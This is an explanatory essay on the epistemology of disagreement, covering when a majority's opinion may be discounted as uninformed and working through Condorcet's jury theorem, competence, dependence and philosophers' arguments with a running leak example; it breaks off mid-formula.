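# Discounting the Majority as Uninformed: When It Is Justified and When It Undermines Itself

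## What it means to discount the majority

Discounting the majority means giving most other people's opinions less weight as evidence than one would if those people were as good as oneself at judging the question. The usual justification is that the others are uninformed. Suppose that ten neighbours own a building together and a damp patch appears on the ceiling of the top-floor corridor. Nine of them think that the roof leaks. Ana, the tenth, once spent a year as a plumber's apprentice, and she thinks that the water comes from a pipe. When the others point out that she is alone in this, she answers that none of them knows anything about plumbing. She may well be right about that, but the question remains whether their nine opinions should leave her much less sure about the pipe, slightly less sure, or exactly as sure as she was before anyone spoke.

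Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, treat this as a problem about disagreement. Mathematicians have worked on a related problem since Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when a majority is more likely to be right than its individual members. Psychologists have studied how people explain to themselves why others disagree with them. Philosophers have written mostly about disagreements between equals, and less about cases like Ana's, in which one side has some real advantage and the other has more people, although such cases are common.

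### Why belief counts as evidence

Ana's problem would disappear if other people's beliefs were not evidence, and philosophers have often written as if that were so. Thomas Kelly notes in *Consensus Gentium* (2011) that one could date the beginning of Western philosophy from Socrates' insistence that a view's popularity in Athens was not itself a good reason to accept it. Philosophers still do not cite opinion surveys when they argue with one another. On this view, an appeal to the majority is a kind of category mistake, because it answers a question about roofs with a fact about people.

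As a counterexample, Kelly imagines believing that the recycling truck comes tomorrow, then seeing that everyone else on the block has put out their bins this morning. He would change his mind, and it would be reasonable to do so. Other people may have evidence that one lacks (a neighbour may have read the notice from the council), and their belief can stand in for that evidence. Even when everyone has the same evidence, anyone can misread it, so another person's reading is a check on one's own. Kelly argues that John Stuart Mill overlooked the value of this check when he called other people's opinions "second-hand evidence" that should merely send a thinker off to weigh the reasons behind them.

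Both considerations apply to Ana. People who use the corridor every day may have noticed that the patch spreads after rain, but she has not. As a former apprentice, she could also misread the stain.

The majority's belief is still not proof, since everyone on the block could be looking at last year's calendar. Kelly describes a group of people who each work through a difficult calculation and, improbably, all make the same mistake. On learning that the others agree, each should become more confident, even though the answer is wrong, because their agreement is real but misleading evidence. Other evidence could always bear on the question too. A message from the council this morning confirming that the truck comes tomorrow might outweigh the bins out along the whole street.

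### The basic terms

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. *Disagreement* (2018), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field, allows any difference in credence to count as a disagreement. If Ana has a credence of 0.8 that a pipe is leaking and her neighbour has a credence of 0.6, they can count as disagreeing even though both think a leak is more likely than not.

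*Competence* is the probability that a person answers a given kind of yes-or-no question correctly. A neighbour who is right six times out of ten about whether a roof is at fault has a competence of 0.6 on such questions. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a competence of 0.5. Competence is different from credence. A man who feels sure of every answer he gives but gets half of them wrong has credences near 1 and a competence of 0.5.

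An *epistemic peer* is someone whom one judges, before considering the dispute itself, to be about as likely as oneself to be right on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sister who remembers a different name for the town where the family once spent a holiday, and whose memory has proved about as reliable as one's own. A *less competent judge*, whom some authors call an "epistemic inferior", has less evidence or less skill on the question. The encyclopedia's example is a child who believes that Hell is a real place at the centre of the earth. Many less competent judges are still often right. The same article compares a person who has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly with a less competent judge who has an 80% chance.

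The definition of a peer includes the words "before considering the dispute itself" to keep the disputed belief from affecting how judges are ranked. The encyclopedia describes someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and who regards an acquaintance, Taylor, as equally likely to judge the matter correctly, since Taylor knows the same basic facts about what the experts think. Asked who would be right if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, this person would say "me", with a probability of over 95%. At 95%, that makes the speaker 19 times as likely to be right as Taylor. This advantage comes entirely from the speaker's confidence that global warming is happening, since the speaker has learned nothing new about Taylor's abilities.

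*First-order evidence* bears directly on the question. A wet joint behind the wall panel is first-order evidence that the pipe leaks. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. If Ana learns that she misdiagnosed the last three leaks, she has reason to trust her judgment about the wet joint less, even though she has learned nothing about this pipe. Learning that most people disagree with her can give her the same kind of reason.

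### What "uninformed" can mean

Many things affect how likely a person is to judge a question correctly. The encyclopedia's list, taken from the philosopher Bryan Frances, includes evidence, background knowledge, cognitive ability, time spent, distractions, attentiveness, intellectual virtues and biases. In conversation, "they are uninformed" can refer to a problem with almost any of these. Three claims in particular are worth separating because each needs its own support.

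The others may lack information. Perhaps only Ana has looked behind the panel. She can test this claim by showing them the joint and seeing whether they change their minds. But usually each side has some information the other lacks. The nine know less about pipes than she does, though they may know more about this building.

They may instead lack skill. Perhaps they have all looked behind the panel but cannot tell a leaking joint from one wet with condensation, in which case showing them the joint again will not help. Lack of skill is also hard to infer from lack of information. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2009) grants that many voters do not know basic facts about the political system or who holds important offices. He points out that parents also do rather poorly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy and educated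 children, and he thinks it possible that they make good decisions all the same. The comparison does not establish that either group decides well, but it does show that failing a quiz does not settle whether someone is competent.

The nine may also be biased. Suppose the building's insurance pays for storm damage to the roof but not for worn-out pipes. The nine could then have all the information and skill they need and still favour the roof because it is cheaper for them. A bias of this kind pushes many people in the same direction, so their errors do not cancel out as scattered guesses might. Bias is also an easy charge to make. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people readily detect or infer biases in others while denying the same biases in themselves. Part of their explanation is that people look inward for signs of bias, find none,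 and treat this as good evidence that they are unbiased, but give much less weight to other people's reports of doing the same. Ana has no stake in the insurance claim that her neighbours do not share, but she might want her year of training to have been useful, which could bias her too.

### Less weight, no weight, opposite weight

If Ana can support one of these claims, the neighbours' opinions should count for less with her, but how much less is a separate question. Her credence in the pipe was 0.8. If it falls to 0.7, when the same dissent from nine peers would have lowered it much further, she has given the nine opinions reduced weight. If it stays at 0.8, she has given them no weight. If it rises to 0.85, she has treated their belief that the roof is to blame as evidence that the roof is sound.

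Discounting an opinion usually means giving it less weight. Kelly illustrates this with an urn that holds black and white marbles in an unknown proportion. One person watches ten draws, with each marble going back into the urn afterwards, and estimates the share of black marbles. A second person watches the next six draws and arrives at a much lower estimate. The first person is better informed but should still revise their estimate downwards. Suppose that six of the first ten marbles were black and two of the next six. The estimates are then 60% and 33%, and the pooled draws give eight out of sixteen, or 50%. This is closer to the better-informed person's estimate, as it should be, but still ten points below it. If there were nine other observers who each saw six draws of their own, the better-informed person would have contributed only 10 of 64 draws, less than a sixth of the total.

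Giving an opinion no weight takes more justification. One way to justify it is to show that the person's competence on the question is 0.5, so that asking them is like tossing a coin. Kelly describes a quite different way, in which he imagines framing a butler so skilfully that the authorities and the public have a great deal of misleading evidence that the butler is guilty. Their belief in his guilt is reasonable, but the framer can still give their unanimous opinion no weight because he knows where their evidence came from. They are uninformed only in that they lack one decisive fact, and the framer can say exactly what that fact is and how its absence misled them. Ana may not be able to say anything so definite about her neighbours.

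Giving a person's opinion opposite weight makes sense only if their competence is below 0.5, meaning that they are wrong more often than right on yes-or-no questions. For example, if a colleague learned the words "stalactite" and "stalagmite" the wrong way round, we can tell which is which by reversing his answers. Ignorance alone does not have this effect, since a person who merely guesses will be right about half the time. The errors must have a systematic cause, such as a bias or a learned mistake.

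People often call others uninformed as a reason to dismiss their opinion altogether. At most, they can show that the opinion deserves less weight than a peer's.

### Evidence and votes

How much a person's opinion is worth as evidence is a separate matter from whether that person should have a say. If the ten owners vote on whom to call and Ana loses nine to one, the roofer comes and she pays her tenth of the bill, but she can still believe the pipe is the cause. A visiting surveyor has no vote, yet her opinion may be worth more as evidence than those of all ten owners together. Votes settle what to do, and people have fewer options in action than in belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can suspend judgment about a claim, but suspending judgment about an action amounts to not doing it. While the owners cannot decide between the roofer and the plumber, the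 leak continues.

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, gives the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the step from knowing better to having a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. Even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent and not from the doctor's expertise. The critique *Estlund on Epistocracy* lays out the argument that he rejects:

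1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows these answers.
3. If political questions have true answers, those who know them should rule.
4. Therefore the elite should rule.

A person who discounts the majority's political opinions may accept something like the first two steps. Estlund disputes the third, a moral claim about power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he argues that even if two people agree that economists know best, it does not follow that economists should get more votes. Conversely, he holds that a fair democratic decision gives citizens moral reasons to obey it, but gives someone who already knows better no especially important reason to believe it is correct.

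The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose argument Caplan discusses in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, holds that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. He agrees with Estlund that superior knowledge entitles nobody to power, but argues that incompetence can take away a person's entitlement to it, because a vote is a share of power over other people. This argument is more careful than the one in the numbered steps, but it too depends on a moral premise about who may hold power over whom. Ana could give her neighbours' opinions no weight as evidence without wanting to restrict their right to vote.

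### A reply that anyone can give

Some discounting is right. If a roomful of six-year-olds believes that Hell lies beneath the earth's crust, an adult has no reason to become less sure about what is there. Kelly argues that giving everyone's opinion equal weight would throw away valuable information, since people often know something about who is well placed to judge. Even Hal Finney's philosophical majoritarianism, which makes average human opinion one's default belief, lets people depart from that default for strong reasons.

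But people who have no such information can say the same thing just as easily. The nine can tell Ana that she is uninformed because she moved in last spring and has never seen the corridor in winter. *The illusion of information adequacy* describes "naïve realism", the assumption that one sees things as they objectively are and that rational people will therefore agree. To someone who assumes this, disagreement itself looks like a sign that the other person has missed something. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* reviews research that fits this pattern, in which participants judged people who shared their views to be more knowledgeable and less ignorant than people who disagreed with them. Both sides of a dispute can therefore think their opponents are uninformed, whichever side is right. If Ana may dismiss the nine because they seem uninformed to her, each of them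 may dismiss her for the same reason, and they still won't know where the water is coming from.

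## How much evidence a majority opinion carries

Before Ana can decide how much to discount her neighbours' opinions, she needs to know how much evidence nine opinions would provide without a discount. That depends on how often the neighbours are right about such things and whether they formed their opinions separately. She doesn't have figures for either, but doing the calculation with assumed figures shows which facts about a crowd matter most.

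### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published the best-known result on this subject in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by simple majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same competence, which must be above 0.5. The votes are also independent, so that one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right. Under these assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1 in very large groups. (The theorem compares groups of odd size, which cannot tie.)

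If every voter has a competence of 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 73% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of 101. The voters behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Tails may well outnumber heads in a few tosses, but they rarely do in a hundred. If everyone's competence is exactly 0.5, adding voters doesn't make the majority more likely to be right.

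The theorem gives the probability, before a group votes, that its majority will be right. Ana already knows how her neighbours split, and she wants to know how probable the majority's answer is given that split. Jaksland (2022) distinguishes these two probabilities in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*. He discusses an example of Kelly's in which each of 50 people has a competence of 0.6. Before they vote, there is about a 90% chance that more than half of them will choose the correct answer. After they vote, the probability that the majority is right may be well above or well below 90%, depending on how they split.

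### From a split to a probability

Suppose that the roof and the pipe are equally probable before anyone speaks. Then h people blame the roof and k people blame the pipe, and each of them has competence p. If the roof is leaking, h people are right and k are wrong, and the probability of exactly those votes is p^h × (1 − p)^k. If the pipe is leaking, the k people are the ones who are right, and the same votes have probability p^k × (1 − p)^h. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that the roof is leaking:

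odds = (p / (1 − p))^(h − k)

In Kelly's example, p / (1 − p) is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If the 50 people split 30 to 20, the majority leads by 10, and the odds that it is right are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. That is a probability of about 98%, which matches Kelly's figure. If the same people split 26 to 24, the odds are only 2.25 to 1 and the probability is 69%.

Each vote for the roof multiplies the odds by p / (1 − p), and each vote for the pipe divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel in pairs. *On the significance of the absolute margin* (List, 2004) examines the odd consequence that only the majority's lead matters, not the size of the group or the majority's share of it. At a competence of 0.6, a vote of 505 to 495 supports the majority's answer exactly as strongly as a vote of 10 to 0.

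This is hard to believe because the formula treats everyone's competence as already known. A thousand people with a competence of 0.6 would normally split about 600 to 400, so a nearly even split suggests that their competence on this question is closer to 0.5. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson infer competence from the vote itself and find that the size of the group then matters as well as the lead. If every competence between 0.5 and 1 is equally probable at the start, a vote of 10 to 0 makes the majority's answer more than 99.9% probable, but a vote of 505 to 495 makes it only about 62% probable.

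The formula also assumes that a person's word is equally reliable whichever answer they give. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out that this often fails even for real experts. Suppose each person blames the roof 90% of the time when it is leaking and 40% of the time when something else is. If two such people blame the roof and a third does not, the probability that the roof is leaking is only 46%. The single dissent outweighs the two votes because these people rarely fail to blame the roof when it is leaking.

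Votes also leave out how strongly people hold their views. In *Beyond Numbers*, Boyer-Kassem imagines three scientists who grade two hypotheses. The first grades hypothesis A fair and B good, the second grades A poor and B fair, and the third grades A excellent and B poor. B wins the vote by two to one, although A's grades (excellent, fair, poor) are better overall than B's (good, fair, poor). Boyer-Kassem concludes that the number of people who believe something is not relevant evidence, and that groups should combine grades instead. The example is a good reason to ask people for more than a vote, but it does not show that a crowd's opinion is worthless, since the grades are opinions too.

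### One expert against a crowd

When people differ in competence, their votes multiply the odds by different amounts. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so one can compare two sides by adding up the weights of the votes on each. The *log-odds weight* of a vote is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the voter's competence. An expert with a competence of 0.95 has a weight of 2.94. The table shows how large a lead a crowd needs to outweigh that expert if its members are equally competent and vote independently.

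| Competence of each person | Weight of each vote | Lead needed against the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 74 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 3 |

The lead is the number of people who disagree with the expert minus the number who agree. If each person has a 0.55 chance of being right, a lead of 15 makes the crowd's answer only slightly more probable than the expert's, whether it comes from 15 unanimous people or a crowd of 115 that split 65 to 50. The crowd needs a lead of about 30 before its answer is as probable as the expert's would have been if nobody else had given an opinion.

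Suppose that Ana's competence is 0.8 and that each of her nine neighbours has a competence of 0.55, barely better than chance. If all nine independently blame the roof, her credence that the pipe is to blame should fall from 0.8 to about 0.40. She would need a competence above 0.86 to still think the pipe was the more likely cause. She should change her mind even if none of her neighbours knows much about plumbing.

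According to *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, a research plan from Uppsala University, philosophers writing about disagreement tend to assume that a person need not lose confidence when a less competent judge disagrees. The plan also points out that people can meet Condorcet's conditions while being less competent than that person, so their agreement may carry considerable weight. One dissenting judge with a 0.55 chance of being right would only lower Ana's confidence from 0.8 to 0.77, so the assumption is reasonable in that case, but it fails when many such judges disagree with her.

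Counting votes equally can give a less reliable answer than weighting them by competence. If an expert who is right 95% of the time and two people who are each right 55% of the time decide by simple majority, they reach the right answer only 77% of the time, because the two can outvote the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. If each vote is instead weighted by the log-odds that it is correct, the expert's vote has a weight of 2.94 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.40. The two therefore cannot overturn the expert's answer, although their disagreement should make it slightly less certain.

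This method needs accurate figures for competence, and it is most sensitive to errors near 0.50, where accurate figures are hardest to get. A lead of 74 people outweighs the expert if each has a competence of 0.51, but at 0.50 even a lead of a million does not, and below 0.50 each vote has negative weight. Someone would need to check about 10,000 answers to tell 0.51 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence. Ana probably can't tell whether her neighbours are at 0.50 or 0.55, though this decides whether their nine votes should change her mind.

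### Estimates and questions with many answers

A large group can make up for its members' poor information in estimates as well as in votes. In Kelly's urn, suppose this time that the better-informed person sees seven black marbles in ten draws and the second person sees two in six. Their pooled estimate is 56%. If ten more people each see two black marbles in six new draws, the total is 29 black marbles in 76 draws, or 38%. That is only five points above the 33% that each less-informed person would have estimated alone.

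Agreement can be even stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Kelly imagines that he is the most reliable of ten people working on the same arithmetic problem, and that the other nine all get the same answer, which differs from his. He argues that he should usually give up his own answer. Each of the nine may often make mistakes, but it is very unlikely that they all independently made the same one.

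The effect appears with only three people. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the two agree with each other but disagree with the one on a yes-or-no question, the one is still 80% likely to be right. If they do so on an arithmetic problem with twenty equally common wrong answers, the answer the two share is 82% likely to be right. Real mistakes are less evenly spread. If many people forget to carry the same digit, they will agree on the same wrong number, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence.

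On the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, a contestant stuck on a multiple-choice question could poll the studio audience or phone a friend chosen in advance for their knowledge. The audience chose the right answer 91% of the time and the friend about 65% of the time, according to figures Kelly takes from James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. The audience could pick the right answer even if most of its members were guessing. If a fifth of them know the answer and the rest spread their guesses evenly over four options, the right answer gets 40% of the vote and each wrong answer gets 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem for this kind of case, in which people need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

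These figures don't come from a controlled comparison. The questions got harder as the game went on, and contestants chose when to use each kind of help, so the friends may have faced harder questions than the audiences. A contestant's most knowledgeable acquaintance may also not be an expert. Audience members voted without consulting one another, unlike people in most disputes.

### When people share their errors

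The ten extra observers at the urn moved the estimate from 56% to 38% because each watched new draws. If they had all watched the same six draws as the second person, the estimate would have stayed at 56%.

Kelly makes the same point about the arithmetic problem. Suppose that the nine others all answer "138", but only one of them did the calculation and the rest copied, directly or indirectly, from that person. Their nine answers then carry exactly as much evidence as one. Someone more reliable than the person who did the calculation should keep their own answer, even though nine people disagree. If eight of Ana's neighbours blame the roof only because the ninth told them to, her credence in the pipe should fall from 0.8 to 0.77, not to 0.40.

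People who copy an opinion usually use some judgment. *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, discusses an argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey against the common view that a wholly dependent opinion adds no evidence. In Barnett's version, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. On Lackey's view, if Chad checked the answer, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is some further evidence that she is right. If he copied blindly, he was not thinking rationally and so was not Beth's equal as a judge. Lackey thinks this already explains why his opinion has no weight, so we need no special rule about dependence among peers.

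Barnett replies that Chad, who blindly copies Beth, is exactly as likely to be right as she is. If peers are people who are equally likely to be right, Chad is her peer, yet his opinion adds nothing to hers. Barnett also describes a case without any copying. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions all rely on the result of a single method.

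Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from opinions one already knew. This is compatible with Lackey's observation about checking. Suppose that Beth is right 80% of the time, and that Chad copies her answers but finds and corrects half of her mistakes, so he is right 90% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is 89%. If Chad had been equally accurate but worked alone, it would have been 97%. Chad's agreement therefore adds some evidence, but less than it appears to.

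A secret ballot would not make Ana's neighbours independent either, because they have all looked at the same stain. If the stain is misleading, it will mislead most of them. People who never influence one another can still be right or wrong together because they share evidence, concepts or methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List 2004) adds shared evidence to Condorcet's model. As Jaksland describes the result, a large majority can do no better than an ideal interpreter of that evidence. If stains like this one point to the wrong cause 15% of the time, a majority of any size judging by the stain can be right at most 85% of the time.

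Dietrich (2008) argues that nobody can justify Condorcet's two assumptions, competence and independence, at the same time, because people are competent across a wide range of cases but their errors are independent only among cases with the same shared evidence. Given a particular stain, the neighbours' remaining errors may well be independent. But if that stain is misleading, most of them will probably be wrong, and their competence on it will be below 0.5.

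There is a standard formula for how much information a group loses through shared errors when its members estimate a quantity and one takes the average. Suppose that n people make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. If the variance of one person's error is v, the variance of the average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent estimates has a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

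m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 1,000 people's errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average is only as accurate as the average of about 10 independent people. A million people with the same correlation would also be equivalent to about 10, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1 / r, where r is the correlation.

Putting this number into the odds formula for votes would be a mistake, because the majority's reliability depends on more than the average correlation. Suppose that 1,000 people and an opinion leader all have a competence of 0.6. In one version, everyone copies the leader on a randomly chosen tenth of the questions and thinks independently on the rest. In the other, each person decides separately for each question whether to copy the leader, and does so about 32% of the time. Any two people's votes have a correlation of 0.1 in both versions,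 but the majority is right about 96% of the time in the first and only 60% in the second. In the second version, there are almost always enough copiers to make the majority follow the leader.

### The dispute about counting philosophers

Philosophers have argued about dependence mainly in connection with their own opinions. Some hold that because equally able philosophers disagree about almost every philosophical question, one should suspend judgment on almost all of them. Thomas Grundmann and Kelly answer that this would follow only if the two sides were about equal in size. In Grundmann's example, which Jaksland reports, one of 100 equally competent philosophers disagrees with the rest. It seems wrong that the other 99 should suspend judgment. Kelly describes a group of people looking at a distant sign whose first word is either "our" or "out". If a large majority read it as "our", everyone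 should become more confident that this reading is correct.

Carey and Matheson object that many philosophers, unlike separate observers of a sign, went to the same schools, took the same classes and had the same advisers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. They add that we usually don't know how dependent two opinions are, or how much less weight to give them. They also doubt that a survey could show which view has the majority, because great philosophers of the past were often as well informed as living ones, and their opinions should count too.

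Kelly accepts that dependence matters. Barnett quotes him as writing elsewhere that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". So the two sides disagree about how dependent philosophers are, and Jaksland complains that neither has offered any figures. To supply some, he uses a lower limit on the reliability of a majority that Krishna Ladha published in 1992. For a large group in which everyone has competence p (above 0.5) and any two votes have correlation c, the majority is right with a probability of at least approximately

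(p − 0.5)² / ((p − 0.5)² + c × p × (1 − p))

This holds whatever the pattern of influence in the group. For the 1,000 people and their opinion leader, the limit is about 29%, far below both 60% and 96%. A low limit therefore doesn't mean the majority is unreliable.

Jaksland applies the limit to a survey in which 931 philosophers answered a question about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are true descriptions of the world. About 75% accepted or leaned towards realism, as did about 60% of the 94 specialists in the philosophy of science. He assumes that the available evidence points to the right answer 85% of the time and that each philosopher reads the evidence correctly 78.5% of the time, so a single philosopher is right about 70% of the time. He chose these figures to reach 70%, which he takes as the threshold for reasonable belief, because those who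 tell philosophers to suspend judgment when they discover disagreement assume that those philosophers' beliefs were reasonable beforehand.

If the philosophers shared their evidence but were otherwise independent, the majority would be right almost exactly 85% of the time. The average philosopher has a 0.785 chance of reading the evidence correctly. Even with further dependence, the majority's chance stays above that as long as the probability that two philosophers both read the evidence correctly is below 0.638. This probability would be 0.616 if they read it independently, so their readings can have a correlation of up to about 0.13 before the majority might do worse than the average philosopher.

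Jaksland considers this encouraging for Grundmann and Kelly, but the guaranteed benefit is small. At a correlation of 0.1, the majority reads the evidence correctly at least 83% of the time. Allowing for misleading evidence, it is right about the question itself at least 73% of the time, and possibly as much as 85%, compared with 70% for one philosopher. These calculations also concern the majority's reliability before anyone votes, so they give the same weight to a 60% majority as to a 75% majority.

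Nobody has measured either of the quantities that the limit requires, competence and dependence. Philosophers have settled too few of their disputes to have a track record for estimating competence. Jaksland thinks researchers could estimate dependence by asking philosophers many questions and seeing how often they agree. But as Barnett notes, reliable people will often agree because they are reliable. Two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if neither influences the other. Frequent agreement among philosophers could therefore reflect shared skill or shared error, and it is hard to tell which without knowing the right answers.

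Carey and Matheson are right that philosophers influence one another, but this alone does not make the majority's opinion worthless. They would also have to show that the influence is strong, or that it comes from a few leaders whom the rest follow. The same is true of larger groups, such as religious believers who mostly learned their beliefs from their families. Ana, too, would need to find out whether her neighbours each looked at the ceiling or heard about the roof from the same person.

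## When lack of skill makes disagreement uninformative

If each of Ana's neighbours is only guessing, no number of them can outweigh her. Lack of skill is therefore the most promising reason to ignore a majority, and philosophers have long relied on it.

### The trainer and the crowd

In Plato's *Crito*, Crito urges his friend Socrates to escape from prison before his execution, partly because people will otherwise believe that Crito could have paid to save him and did not care to. Socrates replies that an athlete should listen to his trainer or physician and not to everyone else's praise and blame, because he will damage his body if he follows people who do not understand it. Socrates thinks the same is true of justice, so in deciding whether it would be right to escape, he should listen to the one person who understands justice, even if everyone else disagrees.

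A large enough independent crowd can outweigh an expert even if its members do only slightly better than chance, so Socrates needs a stronger premise than that the expert is better than any other single person. He supplies one earlier in the conversation, when he says of the many that "whatever they do is the result of chance". He later adds that they would bring people back to life as readily as they put them to death, with as little reason. If the many do act by chance, their competence is 0.5 and the athlete can ignore them however many there are. But Socrates gives no evidence that they do, and it seems doubtful even for diet and exercise, which everyone has some experience of.

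The analogy is also incomplete because an athlete can usually find out who the trainer is, but Socrates never says who understands justice. In practice he follows the reasoning that seems best to him on reflection. Even after dismissing the many, he checks that reasoning against another person's judgment by inviting Crito to refute it. He particularly wants Crito's opinion because Crito is not going to die tomorrow, so his circumstances are less likely to mislead him.

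### Mill on second-hand evidence

In his essay *Theism*, Mill considers the argument that God exists because most people believe it. In the passage that Kelly quotes, Mill allows that people without the knowledge to judge difficult questions may do well to accept what mankind generally believes, or what the most eminent minds of the past believed. He says only "a thinker" should treat these opinions as second-hand evidence and weigh the reasons behind them instead. This goes further than Socrates' advice, since Mill's thinker doesn't defer to the wise or to the many.

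Kelly replies to Mill that other people's beliefs help a fallible thinker check their own reading of the same evidence. Mill would be right if those beliefs only stood in for the evidence behind them. Suppose Ana reads damp joints correctly 80% of the time, a neighbour does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They both look at the joint behind the panel. Ana thinks it is leaking, and the neighbour thinks it is only condensation. He has no evidence that Ana lacks, but her credence in the leak should still fall from 0.8 to about 0.63, because one of them has misread the joint and it could be her.

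Mill was kinder to the majority elsewhere in the same essay. In a remark that Kelly uses as an epigraph, he writes that the human intellect, "though weak, is not essentially perverted". He infers that an opinion held by many people has some presumption in its favour, which a critic must rebut by pointing to another "real or possible cause" of its popularity. In the terms used here, weak judges have a competence slightly above 0.5 and perverted ones have a competence below it. Mill's demand for another cause is sensible, but the word "possible" makes it rather easy to meet, since Ana can think of many possible reasons why nine people might wrongly blame a roof.

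### When one's own advantage explains the dispute

In *Inferior Disagreement*, Priest (2015) sets a more definite standard. She counts people as competent on a subject if they are more likely to form true beliefs about it than false ones, so being right 51% of the time is enough. She argues that a competent person's opinion is evidence even for someone more competent. A better judge who had no opinion yet would have some reason to believe what the other person said, and it would be arbitrary for that reason to disappear just because the judge had already made up their mind.

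The better judge may have more evidence, more ability or both. Ability includes talent, experience and the person's condition at the time, which drink or grief can impair. Priest holds that in all these cases the better judge may dismiss a disagreement only if their advantage explains it. She describes two professors who disagree about whether to admit a graduate applicant. One can dismiss the other's opinion because he has read a damaging letter about the applicant that she has not seen, and he has reason to think it would change her mind. Similarly, a student of English who disagrees with a weaker grammarian about "that" and "which" can dismiss the grammarian's opinion if the student recognises the common mistake behind it.

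Two hockey recruiters, Dixon and Spade, are equally good judges but disagree about which of two players should get a scholarship. Dixon has watched all eight of the team's games, while Spade has missed one, in which nothing remarkable happened. Dixon has more evidence, but for all he knows the disagreement comes from one of the seven games they both watched, so he should become less confident and think again. If Spade's favourite had played terribly in the game Spade missed, Dixon could reasonably have ignored Spade's opinion.

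In Priest's next case, which is about ability, Professor Patterson writes a model essay for an introductory course and reads it through several times. A student then tells him that a comma on page two should be a semicolon. Patterson knows more grammar than the student, but the student knows enough to spot such a mistake, and anyone can miss an error even after checking three times. Priest thinks that Patterson's confidence should fall by less than if a colleague had made the same comment, but that he should check the page just as carefully. Lowering one's confidence and re-examining one's evidence are separate responses. Whether to re-examine depends partly on how much effort it takes, so someone who is sure that the sun is shining may as well glance out of the window when an unreliable friend denies it.

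One might object that the student may be just as good as Patterson at finding errors in Patterson's essay, because writers tend to miss their own mistakes. Priest answers that if we ranked people question by question, we would hardly ever find two equals, and we could no longer say that history professors are better placed to judge history than their students. This is a fair defence of ranking people by general competence, but the objection shows how little such a ranking tells us about a particular dispute. Ana knows more than her neighbours about plumbing in general, but they disagree about one damp patch, under a roof that some of the neighbours have lived beneath for years.

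### Can an outsider count for more than a colleague?

In Priest's third case, Quinn, a professional philosopher, has a theory about when moral excuses are justified. She has already consulted her colleagues, and many agreed while many did not. Her sister Schneider, who is not a philosopher, thinks excuses are justified in only one of the situations Quinn accepts, and for different reasons. Priest claims that Quinn should lower her confidence more than she would if a colleague disagreed. The colleagues had much the same education as Quinn and work in similar places, whereas her sister may have noticed something they all missed.

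A simple calculation does not support this. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, Quinn and each colleague are right 80% of the time and Schneider is right 60% of the time. If one colleague disagrees with Quinn, exactly one of them is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either, so Quinn's credence should fall from 0.8 to 0.5. This holds however similar their training was. Similar training makes two people agree more often, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but it does not weaken the evidence from their disagreement. If Schneider disagreed instead, judging independently, Quinn's credence should fall only to 0.73.

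The order in which Quinn hears these opinions can change how much each one counts. After one colleague has disagreed with her, a second colleague who always agrees with the first adds nothing, while her sister's dissent would lower her credence from 0.5 to 0.4. An outsider's opinion can therefore count for more than another colleague's if the colleague's answer was predictable.

It is also unclear whether Schneider is competent on the question in dispute. Priest grants that even the best philosophers may not be likely to find true explanations, and she claims only that many other people are reliable about what *could* explain something. That would make Schneider a good source of ideas, which would give Quinn an excellent reason to re-examine her theory but a weaker reason to lose confidence in it before she does.

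### Dissent that carries no information

Priest does not put her condition in terms of probability, but doing so makes it easier to apply. When other people reject a view, the strength of their dissent as evidence against it is the ratio

P(they dissent | the view is false) / P(they dissent | the view is true)

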